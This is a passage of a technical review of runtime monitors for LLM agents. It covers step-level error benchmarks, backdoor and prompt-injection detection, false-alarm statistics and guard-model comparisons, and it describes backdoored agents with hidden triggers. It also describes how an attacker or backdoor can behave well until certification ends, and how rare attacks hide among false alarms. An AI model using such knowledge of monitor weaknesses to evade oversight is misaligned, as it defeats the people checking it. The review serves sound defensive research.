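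The score for location alone avoids this problem but is more generous than it looks. The unsafe runs have about 2.3 labelled steps each. A guesser that knew which runs were unsafe and named one random step in each could therefore score up to about 40. Sonnet's 59 is better than that, but much closer to guessing than to the human score of 90. (The tolerance is also narrower than it sounds, because the numbering includes messages from the user and the tools. Three positions usually cover only one of the agent's own actions either way.)

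Results are much worse when the complete list must be exactly right. On the coarse version, Sonnet's list was exactly right in 13.4% of runs. A monitor that called every run safe would have been right in 25%, because the correct list for a safe run is empty.

Wang and colleagues raised Sonnet's reasoning budget from zero to the largest setting, but its coarse score rose only from 45.66 to 46.32. Stronger models released since then may do better.

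Specialised training makes a much larger difference. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made faulty copies of about 32,000 sound runs. In each copy, they changed one step, then had a language model continue the run consistently with the error. The faults include bad reasoning, wrong tool calls, pointless loops and failures to stop. People who checked 500 of the results agreed with the labelled step in 94.5% of cases.

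The researchers first scored models on the step number alone, and the highest score was 71.5%. But the models often gave the right number without identifying what was wrong, perhaps because the researchers preferred to put errors in the middle of a run, which makes the number easier to guess. The researchers therefore adopted a stricter measure, *joint exact match*, which requires the exact step and a description that at least loosely resembles the true error.

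By this measure, four untrained models with at most 8 billion parameters scored between 3% and 9%. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 53.75% after training on the faulty runs. Because all of these models were small, the comparison gives little evidence of what a leading model could do without training.

Liu and colleagues then left one domain, tasks in simulated physical environments, out of the training data. The monitor detected faulty runs there almost as well as a monitor trained on that domain, with an F1 of 83.09 against 83.84. Its joint exact match was much lower, at 38.25% against 52.54%. A monitor may therefore detect that an unfamiliar kind of run has gone wrong but fail to locate the step responsible. This is discouraging for defence against backdoors, because the owner can't train the monitor on an attack nobody has seen yet.

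### Long runs and natural mistakes

People often disagree about where a natural mistake began, whereas the position of an inserted error is known. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. Computer science students labelled the root-cause step, defined as the earliest step with a decisive error that the agents never repaired. In one run, an agent planning a trip mistook a nightly price for the price of two nights. Later checks corrected a different sum but left this one wrong.

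When two students labelled the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time and came within five steps of each other 50.3% of the time. In 38.1% of cases they were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements and discarded runs that remained ambiguous. The human score of nearly 90 on *HINTBench* is therefore probably high largely because its errors were inserted and disputed runs were excluded.

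The best of five existing methods found the exact root cause in 13.2% of the long runs. Zhang and colleagues raised this to 24.1% with a method that picks out suspicious steps, then checks whether each error was already present in an earlier instruction. Their method came within five steps of the root cause in 37.4% of runs. A random guess would do so in about 7%, much less often than in a run of 24 steps. The five existing methods scored 30–36% on an older benchmark whose runs average 22 steps, although its tasks also differ in other ways.

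A common error is to name the step where the failure becomes visible instead of the earlier step that caused it. In *AgentTrace* (2026), a language model searching for root causes made this error in 82 of the 173 cases it got wrong. Naming the later step would mislead a developer looking for the cause, but it could still be useful to a monitor that only has to block the action.

*Error Trace Regression*, which compares each step with a reference set of healthy runs, has more encouraging results. Across three benchmarks, including one of online shopping, it identified root-cause steps with a recall of 0.81, compared with 0.47 for a method based on the probabilities of each step and 0.23 for judging runs by their final outcome. It also reduced the median distance from the true step by 4.1 steps, though the remaining error could still be large. The recall figures do not account for steps wrongly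 identified as root causes.

### Stopping at the right time

A monitor that reads a finished run can use later events to work out what went wrong, but during the run it has only the steps so far. To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues cut each unsafe run immediately after its first risky action and mixed the results with 400 beginnings of safe runs. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.43 at telling the two apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64.35, compared with 80.34 on complete runs.

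The cause was missed risks. Sonnet flagged 87.5% of complete unsafe runs but only 40.25% of those that ended at the first risky action. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a complete run may contain two or three risky steps, which give the monitor more chances to flag it. Still, the monitor would have let most of the first risky actions pass, when stopping them was most useful. The test used recorded runs, so it doesn't show what would have happened after an alarm.

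Gu and colleagues trained their monitor, StepSafe, specifically for this problem. They tested the larger version, with 8 billion parameters, on 1,260 unsafe runs in which the agent took at least one action before the last preventable step. GPT-5.6 Luna placed the landmarks, and a second model checked them. StepSafe first intervened exactly at the last preventable step in 29.3% of the runs, intervened earlier in about 60%, and missed the harm in 10.9%.

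An early intervention still prevents the harm, so only the 10.9% are failures of protection. But early interventions locate the harmful step much less precisely. SafePred, the next best open monitor by exact timing, intervened at the last preventable step in 22.1% of runs. Two other open monitors missed fewer harmful runs than StepSafe, but they did so by flagging most safe runs as well.

For the smaller, 4-billion-parameter version of StepSafe, Gu and colleagues also measured the distance from the first "stop" to the boundary step, where the agent breaks the rules. The mean was 1.94 steps. Whether this is good depends on the length of the run. It would be impressive in a run of 150 steps, but runs in R-Judge, one of the benchmarks they used, average only 5.4 steps. In a five-step run whose boundary is the last step, a monitor that stopped at random would be two steps away on average.

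Training the monitor on its own false alarms improved its timing slightly. With rules drawn from those alarms, the smaller version first intervened at the last preventable step in 29.7% of unsafe runs, up from 26.9%. The share of unsafe runs in which it intervened two or more steps early fell from 22.8% to 19.5%.

*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a window instead of a single step. The window opens at the first observable sign of danger and closes just before the action that would cause irreversible harm. A monitor earns a "perfect" score for a run only if it stops within the window and correctly names the type of risk from 13 options.

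The researchers built the 1,139 runs by having DeepSeek-R1 play both the environment and an agent that put efficiency before safety. GPT-4o labelled the window and the type of risk, and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled them independently. The researchers resolved disagreements by rule, then people checked the runs and agreed with 90.4% of the labels.

| Monitor | Right time and right type | Too early | Too late |
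|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.74% | 31.08% | 0.70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.42% | 31.69% | 0.70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.79% | 64.27% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 29.68% | 25.46% | 1.32% |

GPT-4o had the best score of the 16 models, at 40.74%. It stopped at the right time in 68.22% of runs, but its score was lower because it named the wrong risk in some of them. GPT-4o also labelled the data, which may have given it an advantage over the other models.

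Almost all the timing errors were early stops. Sun and colleagues suspected that monitors were reacting to alarming words, so they replaced words such as "transfer", "steam" and "knife" with neutral ones and ran the test again. This moved 115 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's early stops into the window, but only 27 of those by QwQ-32B, an open model that had stopped early almost as often. Alarming words therefore explain some of the early stops, but most remained.

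A monitor on the office agent with the same tendency might raise an alarm at the word "confidential" in step 2. This would prevent the leak of the price list, but it would also interrupt any harmless task that involved a confidential file. Every run in *PASTABench* contains a hazard, so the results don't show how often a monitor would stop tasks without one.

### The missing measurement for backdoored agents

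Li and colleagues intended ReAgent to find the exact harmful step, but they show this only in examples and do not measure how often it identifies the right one.

ReAgent's detection rates can't fill this gap, because an alarm in a triggered run can be right by accident. With Llama3-8b as the shopping agent and an action-only backdoor, ReAgent caught 52% of attacks and flagged 22% of harmless cases. Suppose that unrelated details set off false alarms equally often in triggered runs, and independently of the backdoor. If $d$ is the share of attacks that ReAgent would catch for the right reason, then

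$$(1-d)(1-0.22) = 0.48, \qquad d \approx 0.38$$

On these assumptions, only 38% of the attacks would produce an alarm that pointed to the planted behaviour.

The researchers could easily have measured how often ReAgent identified the harmful step in the shell agent's runs. Every attack used the same command to delete text files, so a simple search could have labelled that step in each run.

No published study appears to measure how often a monitor finds the harmful step in an agent with a backdoor in its weights. The closest result is about finding the trigger. *IDEA* presents a detector for agents that work from screenshots. The detector marks the part of the screen that seems to control the agent. The centre of the marked region lay inside the trigger in 86–99% of correct alarms for three kinds of trigger, and in 49% for a fourth. The region seldom matched the trigger's full extent, but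 it would show the owner where to look. If the harmful step came several steps later, the owner would still have to find that step.

*Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures how early a monitor can detect a different sort of attack, in which injected text carries fragments of a payload that the agents later assemble. A simple classifier that read only the run so far almost never raised an alarm before the first fragment arrived. After that, it raised one soon enough to stop nearly every attacked run before the agents assembled the payload. But the fragments were encrypted, and their length and random-looking characters made them stand out. Without these cues, detection came later and worked less reliably with unfamiliar tools. When the injected text was conspicuous, reading a single observation worked as well as reading the whole run.

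### How far the results apply to backdoors

The results on mistakes probably understate how well monitors can locate blatant attacks. A deletion during a search for "error" happens at one step and is unrelated to the request, so a monitor doesn't need to trace a subtle error through dozens of later steps. The closest category in *HINTBench* is actions that the user never authorised. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised these actions and errors about the state of the task better than the other categories, and they missed more than 48% of factual and procedural errors.

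Mistakes also leave clues that a backdoor may not leave. In one *HINTBench* run, a tool fails to find a hotel's address and the agent states one anyway. A monitor can detect this error by comparing the two messages. But an attacker can choose a harmful action that contradicts nothing in the record, or train the agent to skip a safety check. Monitors may therefore locate the harmful step less accurately for a carefully designed backdoor than results on mistakes suggest.

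Prompt injections resemble backdoors more closely, because in both cases the agent acts for an attacker. But an injected instruction is visible to the monitor. For example, if a supplier's proposal contains an order to publish the price list, the monitor can check for that action from step 1. A phrase that activates a backdoor can look ordinary, so the first usable sign is the agent's odd behaviour at step 3. Monitors tested on injections would probably raise the alarm later against a backdoor, leaving fewer steps in which to prevent the harm.

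A direct test could run a backdoored agent on the same tasks with and without the trigger, and label the planted actions automatically. It should report both exact matches and matches within a tolerance, and include attacks that spread over several steps. Even with this test, a monitor still couldn't identify the biased purchase from a single run, because a single run contains no evidence of the bias.

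## Missed attacks and false alarms over a whole run

A monitor that checks every step has a chance to be wrong at every step. If it wrongly flags a share $p$ of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, the chance that it raises at least one false alarm in a harmless run of $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 1% and 50 steps, this is $1-0.99^{50}$, or about 39%.

| Harmless steps wrongly flagged | 5-step runs flagged | 50-step runs flagged | 500-step runs flagged |
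|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

A false-alarm rate that looks low for a single step can be unworkable over a long task. Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate tool calls. If its errors were independent, it would interrupt 58% of harmless runs with 50 calls.

Errors are often correlated because the steps of a run share the same request, files and tools. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that without independence, the false positive rate per run can lie anywhere between $p$ and $np$. For 50 steps, each with a 1% false positive rate, the range is 1% to 50%. The rate is lowest when the errors are concentrated in the same few runs and highest when no run contains more than one.

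Suppose 5% of harmless runs involve confidential files, and the monitor flags a fifth of the steps in those runs and none in any others. It still flags 1% of steps overall, but only 5% of runs. But it interrupts almost every task that involves a confidential file, so a few users get all the false alarms. In one of Gao's tests, a monitor that read the agent's text wrongly flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall but 14.3% of those set in the messaging program Slack. There were only two false alarms, so both percentages are very uncertain.

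### Why most alarms may be false

Even a low false positive rate per run can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one run in 10,000 contains an attack, and a monitor catches 90% of attacked runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an alarm is right is

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.9}{0.0001 \times 0.9 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.0089$$

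A million runs would include 100 attacks, and the monitor would catch 90 of them. It would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless runs, so only about one in 112 of its 10,089 alarms would be correct.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) is the classic account of this problem, written about software that watches computers for break-ins. Axelsson imagines a small site whose computers write a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. If a detector caught all 20 but also flagged one in every 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false. If it flagged one in every 1,000, about 98% would be false. Axelsson expected the security officer to learn to ignore such alarms. Security experts already advised anyone trying to defeat a burglar alarm to do it in the daytime, when the staff are used to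 false alarms.

Better recall hardly increases the share of alarms that are correct. If the monitor in the example caught every attack, that share would rise only from 0.89% to 0.99%. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% instead would raise it to 47%.

Nobody knows how common attacks on agents are, but they are probably very unevenly distributed. Most agents may have no backdoor, while an agent with a backdoor triggered by ".txt" might encounter the trigger in one run in five. For that agent, 96% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. The owner can't tell from a single alarm whether the agent has a backdoor, but might be able to tell from the number of alarms. The monitor would flag about one in 100 runs by a clean agent and 19 in 100 by the backdoored one. A clean agent with an unusual job could also set off many alarms, so the owner should compare the agent with another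 model on the same tasks.

### Setting the threshold from whole harmless runs

The owner can control the false positive rate per run by calibrating the monitor on whole runs. The monitor scores every step of many harmless runs, and the owner takes the highest score from each run and sets a threshold that few of these maxima exceed. This works regardless of how errors within a run are correlated, because each maximum already reflects the correlation.

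For example, with 99 harmless runs and a target of 5%, the owner can choose a threshold that only four of the maxima exceed. A new harmless run raises an alarm only if it ranks in the top five of all 100 runs, and the chance of that is 5% because every rank is equally likely.

That 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the owner might have collected. A particular set may happen to contain unusually low scores, which would make the threshold too low. If the owner wants to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%, the number of harmless runs must satisfy

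$$0.95^{\,n} \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

The left-hand side is the chance that all $n$ maxima fall below the level that 5% of harmless runs exceed. If that happens, even the highest maximum is too low to use as the threshold. The owner therefore needs at least 59 runs. For a false positive rate of 0.01%, at which about half the alarms in the earlier example would be correct, the owner would need about 30,000 runs.

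*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calibrated a monitor in this way on successful agent runs from four benchmarks, with a target of 10%. The monitor gave a warning in 56–93% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark. In one run of 20 steps, the first warning came at step 13. These were ordinary failures, so the results don't show how well the monitor would detect attacks.

Gao's results for prompt injections are worse. The monitors had to predict whether an agent would obey an injected instruction it had just read. Gao treated ten attempts at the same task as one case and set the thresholds using 100 harmless cases from AgentDojo. With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 cases where the agent obeyed. It ranked most attempts correctly, but some harmless attempts scored so high that the threshold had to be set above the scores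 of all the attacks.

The main monitors had a target false-alarm rate of 10% but wrongly flagged 18.7–20.0% of harmless test cases. If the test cases had resembled the calibration cases, a rate this high would have occurred less than 0.2% of the time. Both sets came from the same benchmark but contained different tasks, and this difference was apparently enough to invalidate the false-alarm guarantee.

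### E-valuator: adding up the evidence

A threshold on single scores misses a series of steps that are each only mildly suspicious. A *sequential test* combines the evidence as the run proceeds. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) build such a test on top of any *verifier*, a model that scores a run after each step. They use it to detect runs that will end in a wrong answer and suggest that it could also detect harmful runs.

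Let $S_1,\dots,S_t$ be the verifier's scores so far. The test asks how much more likely these scores would be in a bad run than in a good one:

$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{bad}}(S_1,\dots,S_t)}{p_{\text{good}}(S_1,\dots,S_t)}$$

The ratio $M_t$ starts at $M_0 = 1$ and changes after each step. If the owner accepts a false positive rate of $\alpha$ per run, the monitor raises an alarm when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a rate of 5%.

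Suppose the verifier labels each step either "fine" or "suspicious", and its labels are independent. It labels 5% of steps suspicious in good runs and 40% in bad ones. Each "suspicious" label then multiplies the ratio by 0.40/0.05 = 8, and each "fine" label multiplies it by 0.60/0.95 ≈ 0.63.

| Step | Verdict | Evidence ratio $M_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suspicious | 8.0 |
| 2 | Fine | 5.1 |
| 3 | Suspicious | 40.4, so the monitor raises an alarm |

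The threshold comes from *Ville's inequality*, which can be explained in terms of betting. A gambler starts with £1 and bets at each step that the run is bad, at odds that are fair if the run is good. $M_t$ is the gambler's money. If the run is good, no strategy can make the gambler richer on average, including stopping on reaching £20. The chance of ever reaching £20 is therefore at most one in 20, because otherwise stopping then would leave the gambler with more than £1 on average.

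Markov's inequality gives the same limit for a single moment chosen in advance. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) explains that Ville's inequality extends it to the whole sequence. The monitor can check after every step of a run of any length, and the probability of a false alarm over the whole run stays at or below $\alpha$. The actual rate is often lower than the limit. For example, a test that allows 5% might raise false alarms only 3.2% of the time, according to *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026).

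The simple version in the table would be poor at catching a backdoor that stays dormant for most of a run. After ten steps that look fine, the ratio has fallen to 0.01, and one suspicious deletion raises it only to 0.08. This happens because the calculation treats every step of a bad run as equally likely to look suspicious. E-valuator learns a separate ratio for each step, based on all the scores so far, so it could learn that one late jump in the score is enough to flag a run, but only if it has examples of late attacks to learn from.

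#### From exact ratios to estimated ones

Nobody knows the true probabilities $p_{\text{bad}}$ and $p_{\text{good}}$. E-valuator therefore uses past runs to train a simple classifier for each step, which estimates the probability $g_t$ that the run is good. With $\pi$ as the share of good runs among the examples, Bayes' theorem gives

$$M_t \approx \frac{1-g_t}{g_t}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Ville's inequality holds only if the evidence ratio is exact. E-valuator therefore replaces the threshold $1/\alpha$ with one calibrated on the highest evidence ratio in each whole run from a separate set of good runs. This calibration provides the false-alarm guarantee, while the evidence ratio helps catch more bad runs.

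Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six sets of mathematics problems and other questions. The table shows the results on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, when the permitted false positive rate was 40%.

| Method | Good runs wrongly flagged | Bad runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier's score, with an alarm below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| A variant of Ville's threshold, with estimated ratios | 41% | 84% |
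| The verifier's score, with a threshold from whole runs | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

Among the methods that stayed within the limit, E-valuator caught the most bad runs. It also stopped bad runs after 3.2 steps on average, compared with 4.3 for a threshold on the verifier's score that was set using whole runs. But few owners would accept a monitor that interrupts 31% of good runs, and the result doesn't show how E-valuator would perform if that rate were 1%.

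Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) later found less benefit from accumulating evidence. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, they compared E-valuator with a single calibrated threshold on mathematics problems and harmful conversations. The threshold caught about as many bad outputs and raised alarms earlier. The speed comparison includes only the outputs that each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases can look slower. The version of E-valuator that relies on $1/\alpha$ exceeded its permitted false positive rate in one setting, with targets of 5% and 10%.

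The two studies may disagree because they used different verifiers, since combining scores should help most when each score is unreliable. Schirmer and colleagues also found that detection depended heavily on the verifier. Their monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs in one dataset with a verifier trained for the task, but less than 80% in another dataset with a general safety filter.

### Guarantees against an attacker who waits

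A threshold set from whole runs assumes that future harmless runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs, and E-valuator assumes this too. The threshold $1/\alpha$ needs no calibration runs of its own, but the model of how scores behave in good runs must be exactly right and stay right. If the agent gets a new tool or a different kind of task, any of these guarantees may fail, as Gao's results suggest.

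These false-alarm guarantees require no assumptions about attacks, so they don't ensure that any attack will be caught. An owner could limit the share of missed attacks by calibrating on harmful runs, but only if future attacks resembled past ones, and an attacker can deliberately make them different.

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, shows how much harm an attacker can do simply by waiting. An evaluator watches an agent perform a series of tasks and certifies it once the results rule out a high rate of violations. The attacker does nothing until then and attacks afterwards, when nobody is checking. If there are $n$ tasks in total, an unattacked agent gets its certificate after task $S$, and an active attacker causes a violation with probability $v$ per task, then the expected number of violations after certification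 is

$$v\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(n-S,\,0)\big]$$

With 40 tasks, certification after task 10 and $v = 0.5$, the attacker causes 15 violations on average. A stricter test doesn't solve the problem, because the agent behaves perfectly until the test ends.

Singh tested this on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with an attacker who could inject instructions into tool results. The agent passed all 48 assessments. Singh then continued each one with four more tasks, once under attack and once without. The agent broke the security rules in 96 of the 192 attacked tasks and in none of the 191 unattacked tasks that finished.

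The attacker in this experiment acts from outside, but a backdoor can wait in the same way. The agents in *SilentCall* behaved well until the date reached 2026, so tests in 2025 would not have revealed the backdoor, however many runs they included. The evaluator's statistics would still have been correct, but only for the test period.

Continued monitoring helped in another experiment, where Singh applied an evidence ratio across tasks instead of steps and permanently stopped the agent when the ratio reached $1/\alpha$. Although the attacker knew the rule and could see the current ratio, violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 planned tasks. The monitor never stopped an agent that wasn't under attack. Part of the reduction came from the agent carrying out fewer tasks, 12.21 on average, but violations per task carried out also fell, from 0.50 to 0.31.

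This monitor needs a reliable record of whether each task ended in a violation. A bank can obtain such a record for unauthorised payments, but the owner of a shopping agent that favours Adidas has no comparable record. The monitor also can't undo the violations that occur before it has enough evidence to stop the agent.

### Comparing guard models

Gu and colleagues compared StepSafe with other guard models on 4,033 runs from five benchmarks. The guards checked every step, and a single alarm flagged the whole run. The table shows some of the results. In the column for harmful runs, an alarm after the last preventable step counts as a miss.

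| Guard model | Harmless runs left alone | Harmful runs missed or caught too late | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.5% | 18.0% | 66.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.5% | 22.2% | 64.0 |
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 74.8% | 21.7% | 54.4 |
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 80.0% | 27.6% | 53.0 |
| StepGuard | 78.5% | 32.7% | 46.2 |
| AgentDoG | 41.3% | 8.2% | 34.8 |
| ShieldAgent | 34.7% | 4.7% | 30.8 |
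| Qwen3Guard | 48.7% | 75.6% | −7.6 |

*Youden's J* combines the two kinds of error in one number:

$$J = \text{recall} - \text{false positive rate}$$

Gu and colleagues multiply J by 100, so a perfect monitor scores 100, and one that flags everything, nothing or a random share of runs scores 0. Qwen3Guard, a filter for harmful text, scores below 0 because it flagged a larger share of harmless runs than of harmful ones. The recall used in J includes late alarms, so readers can't calculate J exactly from the other two columns.

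AgentDoG missed only 8.2% of harmful runs, but it flagged 58.7% of harmless ones. Its developers designed it to judge finished runs, so using it at every step may have multiplied its false alarms. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest J, but its false positive rate of 17.5% is still high, and the benchmark runs are mostly short. If each run had five steps and errors were independent from step to step, it would flag 85% of harmless 50-step runs.

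J gives a percentage point of missed attacks the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms. If one run in 10,000 contains an attack, this is appropriate only when a missed attack is about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. At that attack rate, AgentDoG would be a better choice than GPT-5.6 Sol only if a missed attack were more than about 42,000 times as bad as a false alarm. This could be true for an agent that controls a power station, but is unlikely for one that books restaurants.

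The table also treats all misses as equally bad. Suppose there are 100 harmful runs, of which 98 would cost the owner £100 each and two would cost £100,000 each. The owner would lose £1,800 with a monitor that misses 18 of the £100 runs, but £200,600, or 96% of the money at risk, with one that misses only eight runs including both £100,000 ones. The second monitor would still look more than twice as good by the share of attacks missed. An attacker who can test the monitor in advance will also look for the most valuable attack that gets through, however rare such attacks are in a benchmark.

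Late alarms vary in the same way. In the earlier example of an agent that emails a link to ten people, an alarm at the second email counts as a miss, although it prevents most of the leak. The labels record the type of harm, such as a loss of privacy or money, but not its size, so one can't use them to recalculate the results by severity.

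## The cost and delay of monitoring

A monitor can judge each action before the agent carries it out, follow the run while the agent works, or review the run afterwards. Judging earlier prevents more harm, but it slows the agent down and gives the monitor less evidence.

| Position | Harm it can prevent | Delay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each action | That action and everything after it | Every checked action waits for a verdict | The run so far and the proposed action, but not its result |
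| Alongside the agent | Actions that come after the verdict | None, unless there is an alarm | The run so far, including the results of recent actions |
| After the run | Further damage, and the same harm in later runs | None | The complete run |

How much harm a monitor can prevent while running alongside an agent depends on their relative speeds. Suppose the monitor needs six seconds to judge a step, and it starts on the office agent's step 3 when the agent copies the price list. If the agent takes ten seconds per step, the alarm comes before it creates the public link, but at two seconds per step it has already created the link and emailed it. Such a monitor is always too late against the .txt backdoor, because a single command does all the harm.

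A review after the run, such as ReAgent's end check, is much cheaper because the monitor reads the run only once. If each step adds $m$ tokens to the record, a language model that rereads the record before each of $n$ actions processes

$$m(1+2+\dots+n) = \frac{m\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. For 50 steps of 1,000 tokens each, this comes to 1.275 million tokens, compared with 50,000 for one reading at the end. Caching, which lets a model reuse its work on text it has already processed, removes much of the difference. The monitor must still produce 50 verdicts, though, and the agent must wait for each one.

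### How DreamGuard avoids rereading the run

DreamGuard, the monitor by Lin and colleagues, judges each action before the agent carries it out. It keeps a fixed-size summary of the run and updates it at every step, so a check at step 500 takes about as long as one at step 5. The summary comes from a *gated recurrent unit* (GRU), a small neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time. Each check has four stages:

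1. A language model with 4 billion parameters converts the instruction, the latest observation $o_t$ and the proposed action $a_t$ into lists of 2,560 numbers. Its weights stay fixed throughout.
2. DreamGuard combines the observation with its summary of the run so far, $h_t$, to get a compact description of the current situation, $z_t$. The summary has 1,024 numbers, and the description has 32 variables with 32 possible values each.
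3. The GRU updates the summary as if the agent had carried out the action, and DreamGuard predicts the situation that would follow:

$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t, z_t, a_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid h_{t+1})$$

4. Two small networks score the predicted situation. The *immediate-hazard score* $u_t$ estimates whether this action would cause harm now. The *prefix-risk score* $r_t$ estimates whether the run is heading towards harm.

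A single prefix-risk score can be noisy, so DreamGuard keeps two averages of it. One is a running average that fades gradually, $e_t = \beta e_{t-1} + (1-\beta)r_t$, and the other, $w_t$, covers only the last few steps. It then combines both with the immediate-hazard score:

$$S_t = 1-(1-\alpha_1 u_t)(1-\alpha_2 e_t)(1-\alpha_3 w_t)$$

The $\alpha$s are weights, and DreamGuard caps each weighted score at 1. Several mild signs can produce a high combined score. For example, if all the weights were 1, an immediate-hazard score of 0.1 and averages of 0.4 and 0.5 would give $S_t = 1 - 0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.73$.

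DreamGuard *blocks* the action if $u_t$ reaches one threshold, *holds* it if $S_t$ reaches another, and otherwise lets it *pass*. Blocks and holds both stop the action, but an owner could refuse blocked actions outright and ask the user about held ones. Lin and colleagues set both thresholds from the highest scores in whole harmless runs, with a stricter limit on false alarms for blocks than for holds.

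DreamGuard first learns to predict what the agent will observe next, without any safety labels. It then learns the two risk scores from runs in which the first hazard step is marked. It needs both the first training stage and the recurrent summary to keep false alarms low. On ASSE-Security, a benchmark that includes data leaks, credential abuse and prompt injections, DreamGuard wrongly flagged 9.8% of harmless runs. Without the first training stage it flagged 92.0%, and without the summary 73.7%.

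One published example is less convincing. An agent has to update a vulnerable software package. Over its first seven actions, the combined score rises to 0.34 and then falls to 0.007. The eighth action, a request to the public index of Python packages, scores 0.92, and DreamGuard holds it. Lin and colleagues present the run as a case of risk accumulating over many steps, but the score was almost zero just before the alarm. Many developers would also consider the request routine.

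### DreamGuard's speed and accuracy

The table gives the average time per call across four benchmarks and the total for 50 calls, which is the delay over a 50-step run if the agent waits for one call at each step. GuardAgent uses a language model to turn safety requirements into executable checks, and SafePred uses one to predict the consequences of each action.

| Monitor | Seconds per call | Delay over 50 steps |
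|---|---|---|
| DreamGuard | 0.025 | 1.25 seconds |
| Llama Guard 4, a general safety filter | 0.22 | 11 seconds |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 1.07 | 54 seconds |
| GuardAgent | 6.3 | 5 minutes 13 seconds |
| SafePred | 10.6 | 8 minutes 50 seconds |

If the agent takes ten seconds per step, SafePred would more than double the length of the run, while DreamGuard's delay would be too short to notice. SafePred's average is high partly because it took 19.4 seconds per call on ASSE-Security, compared with 7.3 to 8.0 seconds on the other three benchmarks.

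The extra time did not bring better detection. On SafetyDrift, a benchmark of runs in which risk builds up over many steps, GuardAgent caught 88.9% of harmful runs but also flagged 66.7% of harmless ones. DreamGuard caught 96.3% of harmful runs and flagged 3.7% of harmless ones. However, this comparison may favour DreamGuard, because Lin and colleagues used other SafetyDrift runs to train it and set its thresholds.

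The SafetyDrift test also appears to be very small. Lin and colleagues don't give its size, but every detection and false-alarm rate they report for it is a multiple of 1/27. If there were 27 harmful and 27 harmless runs, DreamGuard missed one harmful run and wrongly flagged one harmless run. One false alarm in 27 runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate between 0.1% and 19%.

DreamGuard also intervened before the first hazard step in 96.3% of the harmful SafetyDrift runs. Some of the other monitors' early-intervention figures are multiples of 1/31, which 96.3% is not, so the comparison may not use the same runs for every monitor.

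DreamGuard did worse on the benchmarks it had not seen in training. It caught 74–77% of harmful runs there and wrongly flagged 29.4% of harmless runs on AgentDojo. Its thresholds still came from SafetyDrift, and Lin and colleagues suggest that owners recalibrate them on runs from the new setting. Early intervention fell to 34.8% on ASSE-Security, but many attacks in that benchmark consist of one harmful action with little warning. Stopping that action is still in time, so the low rate is a less serious weakness than it looks.

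Lin and colleagues also connected the monitors to a working agent, GPT-5.1, for 48 harmful and 52 harmless cases. With DreamGuard, 35 of the harmful cases ended safely, compared with nine without a monitor. The agent completed 47 of the harmless tasks with DreamGuard and 49 without a monitor. GuardAgent and SafePred protected fewer cases and disrupted more tasks than DreamGuard. These runs had at most six steps, so they give little indication of how often DreamGuard would interrupt a long task.

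### Checking most steps cheaply

*Two-stage monitoring* gives every step a cheap check and sends only the suspicious steps to an expensive one. If the first check costs $c_1$, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a share $p$ of the steps, the average cost per step is

$$c_1 + p\,c_2$$

Monitoring can add delay or cost money. Suppose the first check takes 0.1 seconds and sends 10% of steps to a second check, which takes 6 seconds. The average delay is $0.1 + 0.10 \times 6 = 0.7$ seconds per step, or 35 seconds over 50 steps. Running only the second check on all 50 steps would take five minutes. Most steps are delayed by 0.1 seconds, but the 10% that get both checks are delayed by 6.1 seconds.

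The monitor stops an action only if both checks flag it. The second check can therefore remove false alarms, but it can't catch an attack that the first check missed, and it may release one that the first check caught. The first check should thus have a low threshold for flagging actions. Since most steps are harmless, $p$ depends mainly on the first check's false positive rate, so lowering the threshold also increases the compute that monitoring needs. Pallakonda and colleagues' pair of guard models uses the same design.

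### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the best-documented two-stage monitor in everyday use. It used to ask the user to approve commands and file changes. In *auto mode*, a classifier decides whether to approve them before the agent acts. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan.

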